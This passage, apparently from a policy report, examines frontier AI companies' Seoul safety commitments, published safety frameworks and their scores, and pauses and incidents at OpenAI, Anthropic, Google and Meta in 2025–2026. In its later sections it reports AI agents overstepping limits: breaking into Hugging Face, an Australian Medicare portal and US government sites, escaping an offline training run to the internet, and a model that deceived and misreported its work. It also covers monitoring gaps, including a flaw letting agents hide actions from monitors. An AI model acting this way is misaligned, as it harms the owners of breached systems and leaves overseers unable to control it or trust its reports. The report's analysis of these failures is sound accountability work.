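The American government also wants to see new models first. In June 2026 it issued an order on government review of new models before release. The review is voluntary for developers. In September, the Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British institute until the United States had tested them, Politico reported. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes a senior official as saying, "This has been our policy with every new frontier model." The stated aim was to secure American systems before partners saw the models.

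Anthropic had already launched Mythos 5.1 for a set of American organisations without giving it to the British institute. Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI* that this was the second time in a month Anthropic had declined to submit a model. In Parliament, the Liberal Democrat leader asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, about an earlier report that Anthropic was withholding its latest model.

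On 11 October, 17 days after Politico's story, the Telegraph reported that the White House had dropped its request. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) carried the report and noted that the Trump administration, OpenAI and Anthropic had not immediately commented. American developers may again choose to show the institute their models early, but the reversal gave it no new right to see them.

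### An institution on loan

Critics doubted the arrangement from the start. In November 2023 Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, a group that campaigns against corporate concentration, co-wrote a Guardian article urging governments to legislate for AI instead of letting the largest firms lead. The events of September 2026 support him on one point, because British access to unreleased American models depended on both the companies and the White House, and neither was willing to grant it for Mythos 5.1.

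Even so, the institute is more than most summits produce. It has outlived the Conservative government that founded it, grown to more than a hundred specialists and published findings that a developer might have preferred to word differently. The summit gave Britain a reason to create a government tester and made it awkward for companies to publicly refuse testing. Britain could have built the institute without a summit, and the developers had already promised the White House to let outside experts test their models, but those promises did not specify a government tester. Without Bletchley, government testing would probably have come later or on a smaller scale.

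The companies also benefit from cooperating. They get free testing from specialists who can draw on the government's cybersecurity agency, and a good result from a respected tester helps them with customers and regulators. These benefits were enough to keep companies sharing unreleased models from late 2024 until September 2026. The incentive is weakest when a model is so dangerous that its maker or the maker's home government wants to restrict access to it, which is also when outside testing would matter most.

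Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that the institute should rely less on privileged access, help private testing firms meet common standards, and lead research on problems such as how to trace what AI agents do. That would make it useful even when companies withhold their models, but would move it away from the role it was given at Bletchley. The alternative is legislation giving it the right to test models.

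Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November 2026 that he wanted the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027, to agree a compact on AI. One aim is to let independent experts check whether developers are managing the risks. In the meantime, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he asked the companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation, which they are free to decline.

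## Seoul 2024: the promise to publish safety frameworks

At Bletchley, companies discussed testing but signed nothing. Six months later, the British and South Korean governments co-hosted the AI Seoul Summit. On 21 May 2024 they announced that 16 companies had accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul commitments), which included a deadline. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists the companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI.

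Nine of the 16 original signatories had already made the White House promises. Most of the others came from outside the United States, including Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 from Abu Dhabi, and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) from China. Nvidia, the Californian start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI signed on 7 February 2025 (MLex, 2025), bringing the total to 20.

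In Seoul, 27 nations also agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, such as a model's help in building biological or chemical weapons, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, notes that China did not sign the Seoul Declaration, the governments' main text. The Chinese company Zhipu did accept the companies' text.

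### What the companies promised

The text has eight paragraphs under three outcomes. Companies are to manage the risks of their models effectively, to be accountable for doing so, and to be open with outsiders about how they do it. The first four paragraphs contain most of the substance:

1. Assess the risks of a frontier model across its life, including before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
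2. Set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduces it, and monitor how close each model is to them.
3. Explain which safeguards will keep the risk within the thresholds, such as changes to the model's behaviour or tighter security for its weights.
4. Set out what the company will do when a model reaches a threshold. If no safeguard can keep the risk below it, the company promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

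In the remaining paragraphs, companies promise to keep improving these methods, to give people the responsibility and resources to carry them out, and to publish how they are doing so, unless publication would raise the risk or reveal disproportionately sensitive commercial information. They also promise to explain what part outsiders play, if any.

Each company was to show that it had done all this by publishing a safety framework "focused on severe risks" before the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025.

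The core of such a framework is what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls if-then commitments, under which the company takes a certain step if a model can do a certain dangerous thing. For example, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes the main clauses of OpenAI's framework. (METR is a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, and it introduced the idea of these policies in 2023.) A model reaches OpenAI's "High" level for biology if it gives a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI may not release such a model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model reaches "Critical" if, for instance, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. A model at that level needs safeguards even if the company has no plans to release it. OpenAI later placed GPT-6 Astra at the "Critical"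 level for cybersecurity.

The companies also reaffirmed eight existing practices in Seoul, including red-teaming, protecting model weights and labelling AI-generated pictures. These match the eight White House promises one for one, so they added nothing new for the nine companies that had already made those promises.

### Why outsiders can check it

The promise to publish a safety framework is the easiest to check of all the promises companies have made at government AI events. On the day of the deadline, anyone could look at a company's website and see whether it had published one. By contrast, Wang and colleagues had to guess from a sentence in a policy document whether a developer had a programme against insider theft.

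A published framework also makes later promises easier to check. Once a company has published its thresholds, outsiders can compare them with its test results and releases.

However, the text names no one to check compliance and includes no penalty. A handful of non-profits counted the frameworks and had to decide what qualified as one, since companies may define thresholds by a model's abilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or where people use the model. The only firm test is that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached".

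The definition of frontier AI is another weak point because it covers only models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". A signatory that had fallen behind, as Inflection AI arguably had, might say that it had no such model and so nothing to assess. But the promise to publish applies to every named signatory, and such a company could have published a single page explaining this.

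### Who already had a framework

Three of the signatories had written safety frameworks before the pledge. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, OpenAI followed later that year, and Google DeepMind adopted one in 2024. *From Turing to Tomorrow* notes that the Seoul text drew on these three, so the most advanced developers were in effect asking the rest of the industry to adopt their existing practice.

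The pledge could therefore have affected 13 of the original 16 signatories and the four that joined in 2025. Magic may be an exception. METR appears to list frameworks in order of publication and puts Magic's before Meta's, which came out on 3 February 2025, so Magic had probably published before it signed.

### Three counts

An early version of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from February or March 2025, lists which companies had published a framework at about the deadline. Eleven of the 20 had done so, including ten of the original 16. METR found no framework from seven companies and treated IBM and Samsung separately. IBM had summarised its existing AI governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

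The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog non-profit, assessed the original 16 companies more harshly. On 19 February, nine days after the deadline, it announced that ten of them had not fulfilled every part of the promise. Six got an F, and the highest grade was a B-, for Anthropic. The Midas Project judged risk thresholds vague at every company.

The counts of ten companies that had published and ten that had fallen short can both be right, because four companies had published something that the Midas Project considered incomplete. Meta was one of the four, and so was xAI, which had published only a draft. The other six of the original 16 had published nothing that METR counted as a framework, which matches the number of Fs.

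Nvidia's framework brought the total to twelve, the number METR had already counted in March 2025. The total was still twelve in December. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counted eight of the 20 signatories, including IBM and Samsung, as having broken the promise.

| Position at the end of 2025 | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Had a framework before Seoul | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI |
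| Published one after Seoul | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |
| Published something narrower | IBM, Samsung |
| Published none | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

As far as anyone has checked, the bottom row has barely changed since. The 2026 update of *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) names the same six companies. The one conflicting source, *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025), marked Zhipu's framework as published. It came from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, which has since changed its position. The institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), with evidence up to 3 June 2026, states that Zhipu has no published framework and urges Mistral to publish one. More than a year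 after the deadline, at least two of the six companies were still in breach, and there is no sign that the other four had published frameworks.

### What the deadline changed

The timing of the frameworks suggests that the deadline mattered. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that companies had announced more than half of the twelve or so frameworks in 2025. Since METR had already counted twelve by March, at least seven must have appeared in the first three months of the year, around the Paris summit. Companies published no more in the next nine months. This timing is better evidence that a pledge changed what companies did than anything from Washington or Bletchley, where nobody could tell new practice from old.

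The evidence that the pledge led companies to publish frameworks is still not conclusive. Several of these companies knew that the European Union was preparing rules that would require frameworks, and might have published in 2025 regardless. The two large developers that never signed, Alibaba and DeepSeek, have no framework, but the three Chinese signatories had not published one either, so signing made no visible difference among Chinese developers.

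The deadline also put no further pressure on companies that missed it, because after February 2025 a late signatory had no new date to meet and no summit at which its absence would be awkward.

### What the frameworks contain

A framework can exist and still lack the things that companies promised to put in it. METR went through the twelve in December 2025 and recorded which elements each one had:

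| Element | Frameworks with it | Missing from |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting release | 9 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Efforts to draw out a model's full abilities in tests | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |

Only six frameworks, those of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, have the first three elements, which are the most central to the Seoul text. Three of the six companies had frameworks before the summit, so on this measure the pledge led to at most three new frameworks with all three elements.

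That count may be slightly too strict, because the Seoul text allows thresholds based on things other than capability. Nvidia, for example, scores each risk by multiplying its likelihood, severity and observability. METR also recorded only whether a framework included an element, so a firm promise to stop and a vague one count the same.

### Scoring the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI tried to measure how good the frameworks are. They adapted established risk management from industries such as aviation and nuclear power into 65 criteria for AI. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating (reducing) them, and governance, which covers who decides and who checks.

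They then scored each of the twelve frameworks on each criterion, for a total of 780 scores. A criterion that a framework does not mention gets 0%, a bare acknowledgement gets 10%, and the higher scores are 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% and 100%. Saying that a company "may consider" an action scores lower than saying it "will" take it. They published a reason for every score, with quotations and suggestions for improvement.

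| Company | Overall | Governance | Treating risks | Identifying risks | Analysing risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 22% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 7% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 11% | 16% |
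| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% |
| Nvidia | 16% | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% |

The median is 18%. The three companies that had frameworks before Seoul average 29% and the other nine average 16%, so the frameworks that the pledge may have prompted are weaker on average.

G42's framework ranked third, but Stelling and colleagues note that SaferAI helped write it. A framework that SaferAI worked on is unlikely to do badly against SaferAI's own standards.

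Stelling and colleagues combined the best score that any company achieved on each criterion into an imaginary framework, which would score 54%, three times the median. This is probably the study's most useful result, because the framework contains only promises that some company has already published, so nobody can dismiss them all as impractical. Amazon names the encryption standards that protect its models. Naver promises to evaluate its models every three months, or whenever performance increases sixfold. G42 promises a yearly external audit, and Nvidia promises regular safety drills. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score belongs to a company outside the five leading developers, which Stelling and colleagues take to be Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI.

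Some of these promises may be easy to make, though, because a company whose models are far from dangerous can promise strict measures expecting never to need them.

The gap between typical and best practice is widest in governance, where the median score is 20% and a framework combining the best practices would score 75%. Other industries developed risk committees and internal audits long ago, but most AI developers haven't adopted them, at least on paper. In risk analysis, even the best practices combined would score only 39%, perhaps because nobody yet knows how to do it well for AI.

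### One criterion worked through

One criterion is that a framework should define the company's risk tolerance, meaning the most risk the company is willing to accept, for every kind of risk the framework covers. A description of a scenario is enough, without a number.

Meta's framework lists "catastrophic outcomes we must strive to prevent" for each kind of risk. One is "widespread economic damage to individuals or corporations via scaled long-form fraud and scams". Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 75%, the highest score on this criterion.

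Google DeepMind scored 10%. Its framework sets thresholds for when a model may pose "heightened risk of severe harm" but does not define "heightened" or "severe". The company declines to set risk acceptance criteria for misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, because it considers its thresholds for that risk exploratory.

xAI got 50%. Its framework draws a much more precise line than Meta's: over 100 deaths, or damage above $1 billion, caused by weapons of mass destruction or by terrorist cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. But this covers only misuse by people, and xAI has no equivalent for loss of control over a model.

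Meta's 75% looks generous. Its list names disasters that any company would want to avoid, but does not include how likely a disaster would have to be before Meta held a model back. Stelling and colleagues give an example of a complete tolerance in their glossary: less than a 1% chance of more than $500 million in economic damage a year. They have two further criteria for numerical tolerances of this kind. No company scored above 10% on the looser one, and all twelve scored zero on the stricter one.

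This criterion makes up a third of the score for defining a tolerance, which is 80% of the score for setting one. That score is in turn 35% of the score for risk analysis, which is a quarter of the total. The criterion's weight in the total is therefore ⅓ × 0.80 × 0.35 × 0.25, or about 2.3%. Meta scored 65 points higher than Google DeepMind on it, which accounts for about 1.5 points in the totals. Meta finished roughly one point ahead overall, so Google DeepMind would have finished ahead if it had earned Meta's score on this criterion.

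Small differences in the ranking therefore mean little. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that covers safety practice more broadly, gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

### Wording that leaves the choice open

Most of the frameworks are loosely worded. Companies set thresholds at "meaningful uplift" without specifying how much help to an attacker is meaningful. No company gives a measurable target for its safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its rules. OpenAI describes its measures against misuse as "potential safeguards", so it has not committed to any particular one.

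This matters most for the promise to stop, because it is the strongest commitment in the Seoul text. METR found conditions for halting development in eight frameworks. Stelling and colleagues scored how firm the promises are, and no company got more than 50%. xAI writes that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks are "material and unjustifiable". OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated officer make the final decision.

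Several companies also measure danger against what their competitors have released. Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, so a model that matches a dangerous rival model would not reach it. Anthropic reserved the right to lower its required safeguards if another developer had already released an equally dangerous model without them.

The Frontier Model Forum has defended this kind of flexibility, arguing that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage. Critics object that each company's standard then depends on its least careful competitor, and all of them can lower their standards together without anyone breaking a promise. The Seoul text supports the critics, since companies promise in it to keep risks below thresholds they have set in advance, with no exception for what competitors do.

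No company scored above 10% for looking for kinds of risk it had not already listed. The median score for measures against loss of control is 6%, and what the frameworks say on this subject mostly describes research. In Seoul the companies also promised to give "trusted actors", including their own governments where appropriate, a say in the thresholds. But Stelling and colleagues found almost no evidence of companies seeking outside guidance on how much risk to accept. Google DeepMind scored 10% for mentioning research and industry forums, and every other company scored zero.

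### Promises that got weaker

xAI and Google DeepMind both revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were scoring them, which allowed a comparison of old and new wording.

xAI's February 2025 draft included a commitment to have outside experts test its safeguards. In the August version the company only says that it "may" give such experts fuller copies of its publications. The draft had also committed xAI to notifying law enforcement "immediately" in certain cases, and this too became "may". The draft contained specific capability thresholds, which the final version dropped. In between, in July, xAI had released Grok 4, whose results on cyberattack tests were above the thresholds in the draft.

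Google DeepMind announced its revision in September 2025 under the heading "Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework". The revision broadened parts of the framework, which now covers harmful manipulation. But the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which used to give twice the 2020–2024 rate as an example, now refers only to "historical rates". An "appropriate governance function" has replaced the three internal councils that the old version named as having a role in decisions. The new version also allows the company to consider competitors' risk levels when it decides on a release.

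Companies can have good reasons for such changes. An early threshold may turn out to measure the wrong thing, and the practice inside the company may not have changed. But the signatories in Seoul expected revisions and promised to be open about them, "including their reasons, through public updates". Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the changes they list. If they are right, the two companies published frameworks as promised but fell short of their promise to explain changes to them. Anthropic handled this better in February 2026, when it published a long explanation for dropping its promise to pause unilaterally.

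### How much the scores can bear

Stelling and colleagues scored companies' published frameworks, not their conduct. As in the White House study, a company that keeps its good practices private scores badly, but here a company can also score well with a framework it ignores. xAI had committed to sharing its evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the report that normally contains them. A score based on a framework's wording would not reflect that. The criteria also do not measure whether a promised process is effective, so a company can score well with thresholds too high to catch anything dangerous.

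The criteria are also demanding, and Stelling and colleagues call them aspirational. Aviation and nuclear power developed their safety practices over decades, largely by learning from accidents. A score of 34% therefore doesn't mean that Anthropic does a third of what it reasonably could. The argument for using these criteria anyway is that some AI accidents might be too large or irreversible to learn from, so developers would need good practices before the first one.

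The scoring also involved judgement. One researcher first scored three of the four groups of criteria, a second scored the fourth, and two others then reviewed everything. This kept the scores consistent, but unlike the White House study, it produced no measure of how often two people scoring separately would agree.

The scores are also dated. Anthropic's are for version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, and METR's *Published company policies* lists five later versions, up to 3.4. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have all published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union approached. Its panel of seven outside experts still found that these frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear decision-making authority.

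The panel gave Anthropic a B- for its safety framework, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. Mistral, which signed in Seoul but has published no framework, got an F. Z.ai, which also signed and has no framework, and Alibaba, which never signed, each got a D-. The institute attributes both D- grades largely to Chinese regulation.

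## Promises to stop: what companies did in 2025 and 2026

The hardest promise companies made in Seoul was to stop work on a model whose risks no safeguard could contain. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* reported that Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety, particularly welcomed the commitments to halt. The frameworks' low scores for wording do not show whether companies would stop when a model's risks called for it. In 2025 and 2026 several companies loosened their stopping clauses, but some of them still stopped work on a model afterward.

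### Exceptions for rivals

In its April 2025 framework revision, OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It attached four conditions: it would first confirm that the risk had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, assess that the adjustment did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective" than the other developer's.

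The reasoning is that if anyone can already get dangerous help from a rival's model, holding back a second one prevents little harm. This argument is stronger for misuse than for the risk that the model itself misbehaves, which a rival's release does not reduce. Even for misuse, a second unprotected model gives attackers another tool to try. OpenAI would also judge whether three of the clause's four conditions were met, and outsiders could check only whether it had acknowledged the change. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute. OpenAI did not invoke the clause in any of the three posts on Astra that it published in August and on 1 September 2026.

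Anthropic made a larger change. Its original Responsible Scaling Policy set capability levels and the safeguards each level required. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment.

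Anthropic's publicly stated reasons were that the industry had not reached the consensus on risks it had hoped for, and that a pause by one careful company "could result in a world that is less safe" (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*), because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. Semafor reported that an executive had told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". A board member wrote that the company preferred flexible responses to binding itself in advance.

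Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap, regular risk reports with outside review, and an appendix headed "Commitments Related to Competitors". Anthropic (2026) presented the new version as a gain in transparency and accountability. The reports may well be such a gain, since they could give outsiders more to examine than the old policy did, but promising to report on a risk is a weaker commitment than promising to stop because of it.

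The mast is an awkward image for Anthropic's case. Ulysses has his crew tie him to it because he knows he will want to steer towards the Sirens, and a promise to pause is useful because a company may later want to break it. The promise matters only when pausing would hurt the company, which is when competitors are close. Anthropic already had competitors when it made the pledge in 2023 and when it signed the Seoul commitments in 2024. PC Gamer called the pause Anthropic's "defining safety promise" in a critical article about the pledge's removal.

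Still, Anthropic's argument has some merit. If several companies are within months of each other, a long pause by one of them might change who builds a dangerous model but hardly change when it appears. The Seoul text makes no exception for what rivals do, however, so a company that goes ahead for this reason has broken its promise even if it is right about the consequences.

By February 2026, all three developers that had frameworks before the Seoul summit had made some allowance for rivals; Google DeepMind did so in its September 2025 revision. These clauses also keep changing. Anthropic lists three further versions of its policy between 2 April and 26 May 2026, so anyone who wants to hold the company to a particular sentence must first check which version applied at the time.

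### The late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Outsiders need to see a company's test results to tell whether it should have held a model back. The most extensive dispute about this in 2025 involved Google.

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public in March 2025, labelled "experimental". On 9 April Fortune (2025) reported that the model still had no model card, and contrasted this with Google's promises to governments to report on the abilities and limits of its models. Google DeepMind replied that the model had been tested before release and that a report was coming. *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, covers what followed. Google published a model card on 16 April, the day it released a "preview" version that PauseAI considers essentially the same model. The card did not mention outside testing.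 On 28 April Google added that "third party external testers" had taken part, but did not name them. No technical report published by June named them.

On 29 August PauseAI's British branch released an open letter in which 60 UK parliamentarians from several parties, including the former defence secretary Des Browne, accused Google DeepMind of violating international pledges. They said the release "sets a dangerous precedent", according to TIME. Fortune (2025) reported that they also called the delay "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". They objected to the thin model card and to Google's refusal to confirm whether government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute had tested the model. Google DeepMind told TIME that it had not given the institute access before release.

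Google DeepMind answered that it stood by its testing and reporting and was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul. Much of the disagreement is about which release counts. The model card was on time if measured from the preview, but almost a month late if measured from the day the public could first use the model. The Seoul text sets no deadline for reporting on a model. Nothing shows that Google skipped the risk assessment it promised to do before release, so even PauseAI accuses it only of violating the "spirit" of that promise.

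The parliamentarians have a stronger case about outside testers. In Seoul, companies promised to explain what part outsiders play, if any, and a phrase that names no testers and describes no tests barely does that. The letter's choice of target was less fair, because other companies that made the Seoul promises did worse, including xAI with Grok 4.

### The halts at OpenAI

OpenAI halted work or withheld a model six times between July and September 2026. It explained most of these decisions in its own documents.

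| When | What OpenAI stopped | Reason given | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 20 July | Internal access to a model built for long tasks | Failures that its tests had missed | OpenAI built new tests from the failures |
| July | Research runs in which models could execute code or use tools with internet access | The Hugging Face incident | Runs resumed one by one under new controls |
| Summer, for two weeks | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | The Hugging Face incident and Astra's possible "Critical" rating | Smaller runs resumed first, the largest on 28 August |
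| 7 August | Work on Astra that did not meet new security controls | A threshold in its framework | Release on 3 September |
| From 20 September | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | An agent reached the internet from an offline training run | Training resumed on 1 October |
| 28 September | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests of its behaviour | OpenAI still cited it as a model held back on 18 November |

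OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use produced new kinds of failure that the company's pre-deployment tests had not caught. This shows a limit of safety frameworks based on test results, since companies can't use them to respond to problems the tests miss.

OpenAI's pause on 7 August is the clearest case of a framework working as intended. After evaluating Astra for a few days, OpenAI concluded the night before that it could not rule out the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if, for instance, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing internal Astra work that did not meet stricter security controls. Axios reported that the framework required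 the slowdown. OpenAI acted 25 days before it confirmed the rating, sooner than a company looking for a way round its own rule would have.

The two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for what it does, is harder to attribute. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, gives two reasons for the company's slowdown. One is Astra's possible rating. The other is the July incident in which OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

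The dates make the incident the more likely reason for the pause. On 18 August OpenAI wrote about the two-week pause in the past tense. If the two weeks were over by then, the pause had begun by 4 August, before OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra. On 1 September OpenAI said only that the pause came "after the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident".

Astra, the first model that OpenAI rated "Critical", was not involved in that incident. The agents that broke into Hugging Face during an internal test therefore ran on a model that OpenAI had not rated "Critical", the level at which safeguards apply even to unreleased models.

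OpenAI's monitoring had a similar gap. The company had concentrated on the uses it considered most dangerous and had not monitored every run in which a model could use tools. After July it required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all evaluations with tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It estimated that the monitoring would use roughly 20% as much computing power as the runs being monitored. This substantial use of computing power is the best evidence that OpenAI changed its practice as well as its documents. The company also acknowledged that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework".

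### September's pause

On 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run that was supposed to be offline reached a public chatbot on the internet. The monitoring system raised an alert after about 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run continued for about two and a half hours, according to *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, the Romanian news agency Mediafax's account of OpenAI's report. A month earlier OpenAI had described a stricter rule for its most serious alerts, under which staff should pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This alert may not have had the highest priority, since OpenAI also found that its system had underrated the seriousness of some similar cases. OpenAI went back to revise its procedures for stopping a run.

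OpenAI stopped the run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It did so because an assumption in its safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough under stated assumptions, had turned out to be false. *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* (2026) quotes the company's report as saying that the case "assumed that the model could not access the live internet". OpenAI also decided never to resume training the model involved, which is the closest any of these episodes came to the Seoul promise not to develop a model at all.

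Outside pressure may also have contributed. OpenAI announced the pause on 25 September, hours after disclosing that it was reviewing incidents from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026), an Associated Press report, places the decision amid demands from lawmakers and technical experts for a slowdown. OpenAI's account cites the incident of 20 September. But the company decided to extend the pause beyond the first run within the next five days, while it was also preparing to tell the public about the government websites. No document shows how much each influenced the decision.

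OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". It set teams of AI agents to attack its research systems, and the agents found unknown flaws that let them escape their restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI fixed these flaws and resumed training on 1 October, "11 days" after the pause began. Eleven days earlier was 20 September, when OpenAI stopped the first run, so the general pause was probably shorter.

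The public did not learn that training had restarted until 23 October. A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit that studies AI safety, had published the results of a pilot review from earlier in the year. The two groups had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI itself decided when it was confident enough to restart.

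### The model that OpenAI held back

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but confirmed on 28 September that it would not. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* notes that the September incident involved a different model. In internal tests, GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also went beyond the tasks it was permitted to do. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and on reporting its work to the user (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

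Jain described a trade-off. The new model was less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up on difficult tasks, but a model that persists is also more likely to push past a limit. Holding the model back was as much a product decision as a safety one, because customers would not want an agent that misreports its work. The decision is no less valuable for that, but OpenAI might have made it without any framework.

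OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, attributed the delay to the company's "safety standards" and described new safety reviews that a model must pass before it moves from research to internal use and then to the public. By December the British institute was publishing test results for a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Anthropic and Meta

Days before OpenAI announced its August slowdown, Anthropic pointed to a 186-page risk report and argued that a pause on its most capable models was unnecessary as long as its safeguards held, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Publishing an argument instead of stopping automatically is what one would expect under version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy.

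Anthropic disclosed in a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. It was probably responding to its own incidents. At the end of July, it had disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported.

The evidence on Meta is thinner. ETV Bharat reported remarks in September by its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, who said Meta had delayed a model in its Muse series over safety and security concerns. He was suggesting that the industry did not need to slow down together, and the delay helped his argument. A general reason given in support of that argument does not establish whether the model had reached a threshold in Meta's framework.

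### Eighty-four days

Companies also promised to share information about danger, and one incident shows fairly precisely how quickly OpenAI did so. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to an Australian Medicare portal and reached both public files and some private ones. OpenAI discovered the access on 11 August, during a review of its models' activity, and informed the Australian government on 10 September, according to Mediafax.

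OpenAI took 54 days to notice the Australian incident, which was a failure of monitoring. It then knew about the incident for 30 days before telling the government concerned. During those 30 days it published its posts of 18 August and 1 September, which stressed the importance of transparency but did not mention the incident.

In OpenAI's defence, it was reviewing a large amount of past activity and may have needed time to establish what the agent had reached. The Australian authorities said the agent had not accessed anyone's personal data and that the portal does not handle medical records or individual payments. OpenAI found this incident through its own review and reported it. By 23 October it had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents.

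Even so, a government that has not heard of a break-in cannot examine its own records or warn others who run similar systems. It is also hard to show that OpenAI broke a promise. In Washington and again in Seoul, companies promised in general terms to share safety information with governments, but neither text sets a deadline or specifically requires a company to notify a system's owner when the company's model has entered it. A promise to report within, say, three days would have made the 30-day delay a clear breach.

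### Thresholds or incidents

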